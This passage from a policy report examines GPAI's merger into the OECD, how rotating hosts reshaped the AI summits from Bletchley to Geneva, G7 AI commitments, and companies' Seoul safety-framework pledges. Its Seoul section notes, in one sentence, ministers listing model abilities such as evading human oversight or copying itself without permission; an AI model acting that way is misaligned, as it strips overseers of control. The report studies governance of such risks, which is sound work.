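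CEIMIA's money came from a programme for developing Quebec's economy, and its goals reflected that. One of its five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and it reported that 56% of its projects involved Canadian experts or organisations. Canadian taxpayers could reasonably expect this focus, but it was awkward for a centre doing much of the work of a partnership that had 29 members by March 2024.

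Other governments paid for particular projects. The outside funding that CEIMIA itemises totals about C$8.6 million, including C$5.4 million from the United Kingdom and C$1.5 million from Singapore.

The secretariat had a separate, smaller budget. By 2024 each member's contribution was €54,000, so the secretariat would have received about €1.6 million a year if all 29 members had paid in full. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. National funding for the centres narrowed the gap, but only Canada and France controlled that money.

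### Fifty deliverables

By March 2024 CEIMIA had counted 28 projects and 50 deliverables, and classed 34 of the deliverables as practical applications. The count mixes GPAI projects with CEIMIA's own and leaves out projects that only the Paris centre supported, so it is not a total for GPAI. The results included a comparison of approaches to AI regulation, tools for pandemic resilience and work on making French-language culture easier to find online.

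The data governance group released a trial version of its framework in November 2020, five months after the partnership's launch (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). The framework's most obvious users were the group's own experts, who went on to study data trusts and data justice. There is no good evidence that a government based a policy on it.

The United Kingdom gave C$3.3 million for the work on data trusts and data justice, the largest grant on CEIMIA's list. In a data trust, trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes. Data justice is the broader idea of treating people fairly when others collect and use information about them. The project produced tools for assessing and improving data justice, and CEIMIA presents it as part of its support for low- and middle-income countries. CEIMIA also ran a publicity campaign of 76 posts on LinkedIn and X, which readers shared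 96 times. The campaign drew little attention, and its figures do not show whether a ministry used the tools.

Singapore paid C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse sensitive data without revealing it to one another. CEIMIA delivered an introductory demonstration and described the project as the first multilateral collaboration to demonstrate the technology. Singapore funded the project before there were any results to use, so its funding is weaker evidence of effect than a health ministry adopting the method after seeing it work would be.

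Digital Watch's *GPAI*, a summary of a session at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, makes the most direct claim that governments acted on GPAI's work. It says some countries have put the guidelines into their legislation but doesn't name them. The summary is unreliable because it also treats "GPAI" and "GPI" as two different organisations.

The lack of evidence counts less against GPAI than it would against the OECD, because officials can use a checklist or software without leaving a public trace. Finding out whether they did would require asking them.

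### What the official evaluators covered

ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) reviews Canada's national AI strategy from November 2020 onwards, using surveys, case studies and 38 interviews. It does not mention GPAI or CEIMIA, even in its appendix on other federal AI programmes, probably in part because Ottawa paid for CEIMIA outside the strategy.

Staff at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the strategy's research programme, and others told the evaluators that international engagement had become essential but that the strategy had not fully planned or paid for it. The evaluators recommended looking for ways to fund CIFAR's international partnerships, especially on responsible AI. Canada was already funding a centre in Montreal to build such partnerships, but surprisingly, the evaluators did not consider whether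 it was succeeding.

France does not seem to have published an official evaluation of the Paris centre. CEIMIA reported that it had met or exceeded its own targets, but its indicators range from the adoption of its outputs to newsletters and social media followers. France and Canada, the two countries that most wanted to lead GPAI, have therefore published very little about what their funding achieved.

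### Wyckoff's diagnosis

Wyckoff blames GPAI's trouble on its structure, its budget and its mission.

On structure, he argues that the centres left other countries, and the OECD itself, without a clear way to contribute, so members came to feel that GPAI belonged to its two founders. CEIMIA's own dates partly support this. The first workshop where governments and experts planned GPAI projects together was in September 2023, more than three years after the launch. Fifty-nine officials from 18 countries attended, so there was some interest in joint planning.

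Wyckoff recalls that the founders attracted members by telling them that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Governments also found it nearly impossible to give money to centres that belonged to another country. The budget stayed uncertain and staff left often. The British and Singaporean governments did find a way to pay for projects they cared about, but project grants do not give a secretariat a stable staff.

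Wyckoff thinks the most fundamental problem was the confusion over GPAI's mission. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European governments insisted that policy was for officials meeting at places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should produce practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile the OECD published its definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, and experts who wanted results went there instead.

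The mission does look like the deepest problem, because the founders disagreed about it before the launch, and more money or weaker centres would not have settled what the experts were for. But Wyckoff's essay presents his former employer as the cure for all three problems. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally for networks of bodies instead of one central institution, but Wyckoff co-wrote it, so it is not independent support. Someone from the Montreal centre might put more of the blame on governments that recruited 150 experts and then did not want their advice on policy.

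### Eighteen members and two options

The OECD agreed with Canada and France to host GPAI's secretariat until December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement agreement but failed, so they extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024. At the New Delhi summit, ministers welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future.

Eighteen members joined the group at first, and it met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it gave GPAI's executive council two options. GPAI could keep its governance and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep the GPAI name. The council chose the merger the same day. The alternative would have left the centres and the unclear mission in place, and members would have had less than four months to find a new host for the secretariat.

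Agreeing on the details took until the last week of the hosting arrangement. In early June the council approved the plan on condition that the drafters clarify the role of the centres, and one member then asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget. The final text went to ministers on 26 June. They had until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement ended, to respond, and the secretariat would treat silence as approval.

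At another meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, India announced the merger of GPAI with the OECD's AI work. The merger brought together 44 countries. The OECD (2024) promised that the centres would "continue to take an active role". They kept a seat on the new steering group and the right to propose projects, but they attend the plenary, where members take decisions, only as observers. OECD staff now draft the reports and the plenary approves them. If a centre wants to run a project outside the agreed programme, it must use a separate "affiliated" brand, give members three weeks to comment and find its own funding.

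The experts also lost some formal power. Non-government members used to have a majority on the committee that planned GPAI's work, but the steering group that replaced it makes no decisions. This settled the argument about the mission mostly in the governments' favour, although the experts' work now has a more direct route into OECD policy.

Annual dues also fell from €54,000 to €20,000 for members that do not already pay into the OECD's main budget. Eight of the 46 member countries are outside the OECD, so their dues total about €160,000 a year. The partnership therefore depends mainly on money that OECD members were already paying.

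### What the merged partnership has done

The partnership has grown little since the merger. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, raising membership from 44 to 46 countries, plus the EU. New members must adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, be able to nominate qualified experts and show, in the words of *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights". The members admitted Saudi Arabia by consensus, so they either were satisfied with its record or did not apply the last condition very strictly.

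The expert community has grown from about 150 people to over 500, mostly because the OECD's network of experts joined it. In May 2025 the OECD and the three centres held a workshop in Tokyo on diversity, cooperation and sustainable development. More than 170 experts and officials from 40 countries attended, according to CEIMIA's *April to September 2025 past events*. CEIMIA lists the workshop as an "associated" project, so the centres appear to be following the new rule on branding.

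The OECD now publishes the partnership's reports as OECD papers. *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), for example, draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they use and govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD.AI website, which now carries GPAI's name beside the OECD's, hosts a policy toolkit, the index of how countries apply the OECD principles, and the G7's reporting framework for AI developers. *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series on developers' submissions to version 2.0 of that framework.

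Little of this is due to the merger. The OECD was publishing AI papers, collecting national policies and tracking incidents before July 2024, and it would very likely have continued. The merger did give India, Senegal and the other members from outside the OECD the power to approve or block the partnership's work on the same terms as everyone else. It is hard to tell from a finished report whether they have used it.

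The OECD has not always kept up with the change either. A national official added GPAI to the OECD's policy database in May 2026, and an OECD analyst updated the entry nine days later. The entry, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), still describes four working groups and two centres.

The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, has been looking for other sources of money. Its federal agreement was due to end in September 2025. Two months later it published *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (CEIMIA, 2025), on how to make different countries' AI rules and technical systems work together, with support from Google's charitable arm. Wyckoff had warned that money from large technology companies comes with conditions. Google also has an interest in the subject, since a company that operates in many countries gains from compatible rules. That doesn't make the report wrong, but CEIMIA now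 has to show its independence from companies as well as from Canada. In June 2026 it still called itself "a key player" in GPAI (CEIMIA, 2026).

### Did GPAI fail?

GPAI clearly failed to become what Canada and France proposed. It never produced regular scientific assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and after four years its members gave up its independence, turning down a chance to keep it separate from the OECD. GPAI produced plenty of work, but there is little evidence that anyone used it and none that it affected what a government did.

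Others think GPAI was a useful trial. When it had 29 members, CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, wrote that the partnership perhaps had the strongest support from states of any international AI organisation. Wyckoff calls GPAI's growth from 15 to 29 members its most demonstrable success and expects the merged body to be much stronger than its two parts.

GPAI's growth extended the OECD's reach to only a few more countries, though one of them, India, is very large. Only six of GPAI's members in July 2024 were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Argentina and Brazil had already adhered to the OECD principles in 2019, before GPAI existed.

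The OECD might also have recruited non-member countries without GPAI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* pointed out in 2020 that the OECD's new AI observatory would have to represent such countries to become the centre of global AI policy. The OECD could have opened its own working party to them then, without paying for a second secretariat or waiting four years.

But some of these countries might not have accepted an invitation to an OECD committee. When the executive council chose the merger, it asked the drafters to keep GPAI's identity and brand, and the final text includes several commitments to equal standing for OECD members and other countries. Governments negotiated over this until the last week, which they would hardly have done if they had been happy to join the OECD's existing committee. GPAI's most useful product was therefore probably a set of terms on which India and a few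 others were willing to work inside the OECD. Four years and more than C$15 million in public money was a lot to spend on that, though the spending will look more worthwhile if those countries start to change what the OECD publishes.

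## Comparing hosts: what rotating chairs did to the summits

GPAI changed little under its first three hosts, partly because the same two national centres did most of the work throughout. The AI summits have no such centres and no permanent staff, so each host has had much more freedom to shape them. The first host wanted governments to face the dangers of the most capable AI, but by the third summit they were mostly discussing how to use and profit from AI. The change of host partly explains this shift.

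### What a chair can do

Jonas Tallberg, a Swedish political scientist, has studied the chairs of negotiations in the European Union, in world trade talks and at UN environmental conferences. He argues that governments give chairs special powers because negotiations among equals tend to stall. Governments all want their own subjects discussed and are reluctant to admit how far they would compromise, so they can miss a deal that all of them would have accepted. A chair deals with the first problem by setting the agenda, and with the second by talking to each government in private, learning what it would accept and drafting a compromise.

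A chair can also use these powers for its own benefit without forcing anyone to do anything. Suppose three governments care about how much of a declaration deals with severe risks. Government A would sign a text that gives the subject 20 to 60% of its length, B would sign at 30 to 80%, and C at 10 to 50%. All three would sign anything from 30 to 50%. A chair worried about severe risks can propose 50%, a chair looking for investment can propose 30%, and either can truthfully say that everyone agreed.

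EU governments take turns chairing the Council, where their ministers meet, and Tallberg found that they tolerate some favouritism from the chair because each will have a turn. Summit hosts face weaker limits. An EU presidency needs enough votes to pass a law, but a summit declaration has no voting rule, and a government that dislikes it doesn't sign. In the example, a host willing to lose B's signature could go down to 20%. Most participants will also never host a summit, so they cannot expect to recover later what they concede now.

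Summit hosts help choose their successors. There is no formal procedure, according to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of released cabinet papers from the Swiss communications and foreign ministries. The previous, current and next hosts consult informally, and the current host has the main say. Switzerland wanted the 2027 summit, so its officials sought India's support from December 2024. They took a co-chair's role in India's working groups, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum and budgeted 130,000 Swiss francs for the bid. A country that needs the current host's support has little reason to complain that the host is neglecting an older promise.

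### Four hosts and four purposes

| Summit | Host's main aim | Who signed, and when | Who stayed out | Severe risks in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Agreement on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU (1 November 2023) | None of the countries attending | The main subject of the planned follow-up work |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024); ministers of 27 countries and the EU (22 May) | China, from the ministers' statement | 4 of 19 paragraphs in the ministers' statement |
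| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, and France as a technology centre | 58 countries (11 February 2025); 62 countries, the EU and the African Union (December 2025) | The United States and the United Kingdom | None, beyond a nod to the earlier summits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | 88 countries and organisations (21 February 2026) | None of the leading AI powers | None; a general passage on secure and trustworthy AI |

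Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first summit to draw attention to the dangers of fast-improving AI. According to a UK government press release, the declaration's signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. A minister told Parliament that in the months before the summit the government had also pressed leading developers to publish their safety policies. China and the United States both signed the declaration, a considerable diplomatic success for a new forum.

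South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair, gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, shows that the results differed between leaders and ministers. The leaders mentioned frontier AI in only one of their nine paragraphs. The ministers went further than the Bletchley signatories had, listing abilities that could make a model severely dangerous, such as helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, evading human oversight, or copying itself without permission. The ministers' four paragraphs on severe risks contain about a third of the words in their statement.

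Almost the same countries signed the ministers' statement at Seoul as had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand joined, while Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. The summits' most detailed text on severe risks therefore lacks the signature of China, the second-largest AI power.

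As host, France changed the summits' focus. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality" and to showcase 50 projects in the public interest. The organisers involved more than 700 people and organisations in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society groups. The Swiss ministries noted that the summit also served to present France as a centre of innovation, and that governments there outbid one another with investment pledges in the hundreds of billions.

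The Paris summit produced some new institutions. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) lists an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, concerns open and inclusive AI, digital divides and the environment. On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there.

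Published counts of the Paris signatories differ mainly because governments kept signing. The Brussels Times counted 58 countries on the closing day. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union, which is consistent with the 62 countries and two unions that Kirton reported in December 2025. The signatories included China.

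The United States and the United Kingdom refused for different reasons. The US government did not immediately explain its refusal, according to Reuters, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that his government would do everything it could to defend American leadership in AI. A British spokesperson told reporters that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The prime minister's spokesperson also told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, so it may have had other motives, such as staying close to Washington. If the stated reason was the real one, Britain was like government B in the example, and the French hosts lost its signature by offering too little on security.

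India, the first developing country to host, called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. India's government counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Bletchley and New Delhi are the only summits where all three signed the main text. Signatories agreed at Bletchley that AI could cause a catastrophe, but at New Delhi they agreed on much less contentious goals, such as wider access to the technology.

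### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. At Seoul, the ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without precautions, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They set a loose deadline, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit.

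The promise to develop proposals on severe AI risks is one of the few in the series that an outsider could check, by seeing whether the proposals existed by a given date. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented it as 27 nations signing up to develop proposals over the coming months. The ministers' wording was weaker, since they only planned to collaborate and hoped to have something ready.

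France set up a working group on governance before the Paris summit. Its co-chairs, the Indian official Singh and the French official Verdier, reported in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. The group was meant to find points of consensus and map the fields and needs of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics guidelines. The map included safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say how they will limit severe risks, as one subject among many. Such a map can help governments divide up the work, but it does not propose a threshold.

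The Paris statement contained no thresholds and no new date for them. The governments that met in New Delhi a year later did not return to the subject, and there is no sign that the Seoul signatories ever put joint proposals before a summit. Nobody appears to have announced that the work had stopped, and without a secretariat, no official had the job of reporting that a deadline had passed.

France and India, the next two hosts, dropped a plan in the statement their own ministers had signed at Seoul. This seems to have done almost no harm to their reputations. Volunteers in Toronto check each year whether G7 governments have kept some of their promises, but no comparable group has tracked the Seoul plan.

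The idea of thresholds survived among the companies, which made their own pledge about them at Seoul. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also built on commitments made at the summits. Responsibility for the subject thus moved to individual companies and regulators, and the joint work of agreeing on how much risk is too much, which only governments could do, disappeared.

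### G7 promises under different presidencies

The G7 is a useful comparison because its presidency also rotates but its membership stays the same. Kirton's tables can be used to count how many commitments its leaders made on digital subjects and how many of those were on AI.

| Year | Presidency | Digital commitments | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Canada | 24 | 24 |
| 2019 | France | 22 | 1 |
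| 2020 | United States | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | United Kingdom | 11 | 1 |
| 2022 | Germany | 23 | 0 |
| 2023 | Japan | 54 | 6 |
| 2024 | Italy | 33 | 25 |
| 2025 | Canada | 70 | 47 |

Some of these counts are slightly uncertain. Kirton's list for 2018 shows 23 commitments, not 24. For 2025 he gives totals of 47 and 49, while his list has 48 entries, and the digital total for that year includes quantum technology. The 25 for 2024 include two promises that leaders made twice in the same document, to launch an action plan on AI at work and to develop a brand for organisations that follow the G7's code of conduct. None of this changes the overall pattern. Leaders made almost no promises about AI for four years, even though France and Germany kept other digital subjects on the agenda, and then made many under Japan and Italy.

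The rise after 2022 probably has little to do with who held the presidency, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and any host would have put generative AI on the agenda the next year. The drop after 2018 looks more like an effect of rotation. Canada had made AI a priority of its presidency. France also cared about AI and was planning GPAI with Canada at the time, but Emmanuel Macron's summit at Biarritz produced only one commitment on it.

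Kirton also counts the commitments that dealt with risk, finding 21 of 24 in 2018, or 88%, and eight in 2025, or 17%. The 2025 percentage barely depends on which total is right, but the 2018 figure is doubtful. Kirton marks the risk commitments individually for 2025 but not for 2018. His 2018 count leaves only three commitments that did not deal with risk, yet more than three on the list have no obvious connection with it, including promoting the use of AI by small firms, encouraging investment, and involving women in developing AI. He did not count similar promises from 2025 about skills and women's participation as risk commitments.

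On a stricter reading, 11 of the 23 listed commitments from 2018 plainly concern a hazard, such as loss of privacy, poor security or bias, and about five more arguably do, which would put the share between 48% and 70%. The fall to 17% is still large, but smaller than in Kirton's figures. It is also weak evidence about frontier AI, because none of the listed commitments from either year is about the severe risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul.

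Canada hosted both summits, seven years apart, and Donald Trump was the American president at both. Kirton writes that Trump was "fully on board" each time and that the Canadian hosts deliberately moved the emphasis from risks to rewards. A change of host country therefore cannot explain the shift, nor can a change of American president in any simple sense. Trump's second administration was much more hostile to AI regulation than his first, which had backed the OECD principles, but Canada also had a new prime minister by then and was worried about growth and productivity.

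One piece of G7 work, Japan's Hiroshima process, passed from host to host. Italy's G7 promised in 2024 to support the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, and in 2025 the leaders at Kananaskis promised to raise awareness of it. Their list omitted the brand that leaders had promised twice in 2024. Permanent staff at the OECD could keep the framework going when the presidency changed, whereas the Seoul thresholds had no such staff.

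### How much was due to Washington

The strongest rival explanation is that the summits dropped severe risks because the United States, their most important participant, no longer wanted to discuss them after its change of government. President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration opposed much of what its predecessor had supported at Bletchley and Seoul. Most frontier developers are American companies, which made the US position especially important.

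The dates do not fit this account of Paris very well, and France's choices explain most of the agenda. The governance working group met for seven months before the summit, so it must have started in mid-2024, when Joe Biden was president. The January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues already describes the French programme, with its tracks on work, innovation and culture, as an example of a broader agenda. Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU governments had voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February. The Council then circulated the statement with only a minor change to the title (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

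The delay that led to the missed deadline on thresholds also began before Trump took office. The Seoul signatories had eight months to draft proposals while Biden was president, and they published none. Some of them may have lost interest after Trump won the election in November 2024, but by then they had already had more than five months to produce a draft.

The US position mattered much more for what happened next. A new host in 2026 might have revived the thresholds if the US government had wanted them, but the head of the American delegation in New Delhi said that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States would probably not have signed a declaration with firm language on severe risks. India also had its own reasons to focus on development, so the two influences are hard to separate. Most likely, France's choice took severe risks off the agenda and American opposition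 discouraged anyone from putting them back.

Other causes contributed to the same shift. Governments had come to see AI as a source of growth and a contest with rivals, as the investment pledges in Paris showed. More governments were also invited, and many of the newcomers had no frontier developers. These governments can do little about thresholds but can gain a good deal from access to computing power and training.

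### What rotation gained

Despite its losses, the series gained support for its final texts, from 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley to 88 countries and organisations at New Delhi. The Swiss ministries observed that industrialised countries had dominated the first three summits and that few representatives came from poorer countries other than India. A series run permanently from London might not have attracted the same interest from Africa and Asia. China also returned in Paris after staying out of the Seoul statement, but it has signed nothing on severe risks at the summits since Bletchley.

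Hosts also pay for the summits. The Swiss ministries put the cost of Bletchley at about 43 million Swiss francs and gave two figures for Paris, first €13 million without security and later about 11 million francs. Governments spend this much partly because hosting lets them shape the meeting. Switzerland's reasons for hosting are unusually well documented, and several were about national interests. The ministries wanted to show off Swiss AI research and encourage small firms to adopt the technology. They also wanted to protect Geneva's position as a seat of international organisations at a time when the UN's headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York and Gulf cities were competing for the same institutions.

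These motives match Tallberg's account of chairs who serve both the group and themselves. They are reasonable, and summits need willing hosts. But they encourage hosts to favor visible events and new initiatives, and a host gets little credit for finishing work that another country started.

The gain in breadth also matters less than it did in 2023, because the UN now offers it too. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. A summit series cannot be more inclusive than that. Its particular strength was that it could bring together frontier developers and the few governments that oversee them.

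### Proposals for a steadier series

Velasco and colleagues had warned in a memo that the series relied on what each host could organise at short notice, and that the first summits had benefited from hosts who knew a lot about advanced AI safety, which later hosts might not. They credited the series with successes and recommended keeping its core focus on the international governance of advanced AI, which no other forum covered specifically.

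Their main proposal was to divide each summit into two tracks. In the first, a small group of governments would deal with the risks and governance of advanced AI, and political declarations would focus on that work. The criteria for joining might include a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts or regulation. The second track would be open to many more countries and would cover uses of AI in the public interest, with an agenda set by the host. Under this model, France could have had the Paris programme it wanted without displacing the Seoul thresholds.

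To preserve continuity, the memo recommended a small core staff who would stay from one summit to the next, alongside a team appointed by each host. Three successive hosts would coordinate, and the core group would keep a multi-year plan. Officials would also hold technical meetings between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises. Countries would bid to host, and the core group would choose the winner two years ahead. Each host would still have the final say on what its summit produced.

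Because the plan gives the host the final word, a host could still let an unfinished promise lapse, although permanent staff would at least make the lapse public. The plan would also lose some of the benefits of rotation, because only members of the core group could host. India might qualify, but a country with neither leading developers nor a large AI industry might not.

Others will object to the memo's suggestion that the leading AI laboratories join the core track, as observers if only governments can be members. Two of the memo's authors work for Google DeepMind. The laboratories know things that governments need, and Bletchley would have been much less useful without them. But a group that sets thresholds for companies should be careful about letting those companies help set them. Another author, Morse, has studied how FATF's public list pushes governments to act, yet the memo recommends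 nothing like that list. Its recommendations would make broken promises easier to notice but add no penalty for them.

In a July 2026 review of their own recommendations, Velasco and colleagues found that the summits had grown in scale and participation but still relied on informal arrangements, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat, which limited their long-term influence on policy. They again called for two tracks, along with a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings. They were concerned that growing public engagement could come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI.

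Some practices have moved in the direction the memo proposed. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president, announcing Geneva as the next venue, named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028, which gave the Emirates about two years to prepare. The informal consultation among three hosts also resembles the memo's proposal. But the Swiss ministries said this arrangement had simply developed, so the memo probably deserves little credit for it.

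### Geneva in June 2027

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity for all through AI and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the summit's direction. A series of public events called Road to Geneva will lead up to it.

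Switzerland has some advantages as a host for serious negotiations. It has no frontier developer to protect, and its ambassador Thomas Schneider, who set out the path to Geneva in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026), previously chaired the Council of Europe committee that worked on the AI convention. The consultation reported in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) found broad agreement that Switzerland should offer trusted convening, practical governance and tools that stay useful after the summit.

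The early planning documents focused more on the event than on negotiation. A draft budget from December 2025 came to 4.9 million francs before a margin for overruns. It allotted 305,000 francs to branding and 85,000 francs, less than 2%, to meetings of the roughly five working groups preparing the summit's substance. The budget excludes officials' time, so it understates the work on policy. Still, the planners expected the working groups to agree on declarations or similar results before the summit, which is a lot to do in a few online sessions and one meeting each in Geneva.

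Switzerland is relying on sponsors to fund part of the 2027 Geneva AI summit. An early list of benefits offered companies and other organisations that paid at least 250,000 francs a place on a panel in the official programme and six admissions to the core summit, which is otherwise by invitation only. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) put the cost of the main event at around 6 million francs and stated that sponsors would not influence its direction, official agenda or political results. Even if the government keeps that promise, paying companies can still get more chances to be heard.

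Swiss ministers have given mixed signals about how ambitious the summit will be. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said that AI governance must work in practice and that people in developing countries should share in AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that two days later he called international governance good if it was "minimal". A host that wants minimal rules is unlikely to use the chair to press other governments towards thresholds.

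Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 other Swiss members of parliament proposed that Switzerland use its AI summit to start an international process towards a binding agreement on severe risks from especially capable AI. The government opposes the motion, although it partly shares the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Its caution is understandable, since a binding agreement would need the support of the United States and China, and a host that tried and failed to get one would have achieved little for the money it spent.

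Reviving the work on thresholds would be a smaller step that needs no treaty. Governments could start with a report on what the 27 countries have done since May 2024. Switzerland was one of them, so it could present the report as a continuation of its own unfinished work.

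## Checking companies against their pledges

Governments at the AI summits never agreed on thresholds for severe risks, so the pledge companies made at Seoul is still the main international promise on the subject. It is easier to check than most government promises because each company had to publish a document by a fixed date. Researchers have compared those documents with the pledge, with each other and with their later versions.

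### What the companies promised at Seoul

The UK government announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later, 01.AI and MiniMax from China and Magic and NVIDIA from the United States.

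Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents) sets out what the framework should contain. A company should name the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds.

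The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carry this out, to share more sensitive details with their home governments, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking them. They may change their approach as the science develops, but they must publish updates that give their reasons.

A separate paragraph commits the companies to a list of good practices, such as hiring outsiders to attack their models, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and labelling AI-generated audio and images. The list is mostly old and closely follows the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) counts nine Seoul signatories that had already signed those.

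The newer promises are more demanding than anything governments signed at the summits. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one, and the pledge includes no penalty for breaking it.

### Who published a framework

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, the list included 12 of the 20 signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A corpus released by an Oxford researcher in September 2026 covers the same 12 companies, so none of the others seems to have caught up in the 19 months after the deadline.

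The twelve all published by March 2025, though xAI put out only a draft on the first day of the Paris summit and took until August to finish it. By the time the summit opened, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, had released a tracker that graded the companies on the Seoul pledge. The group found that most of the first 16 companies had failed to meet some part of the pledge, and Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta had published a framework by then, so the group was also judging what the documents contained. Its grades are its own opinion of quality, whereas METR's list records only whether a company published.

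The British and Korean governments announced the pledge together, but neither seems to have published its own account of who kept it.

### What the pledge changed

The first three frameworks came before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge cannot explain them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul announcement. METR (2025) analysed these three in August 2024 and added nine more in March 2025.

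The pledge probably led to most of the nine frameworks. Several companies published theirs in the days around the Paris deadline, when nothing else required them to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, and California had not yet passed its law on frontier AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers that did not sign, have published no framework. But comparing them with the signatories is weak evidence, because companies that already planned to publish were probably more willing to sign, and the three Chinese companies that did sign have not published either.

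The nine new corporate policies in nine months are better documented than most of the five bodies' results. But they are only written policies, and they vary considerably in what they cover. The table combines METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which records whether each policy contains certain elements, with overall scores from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management.

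| Company | First framework | Names capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
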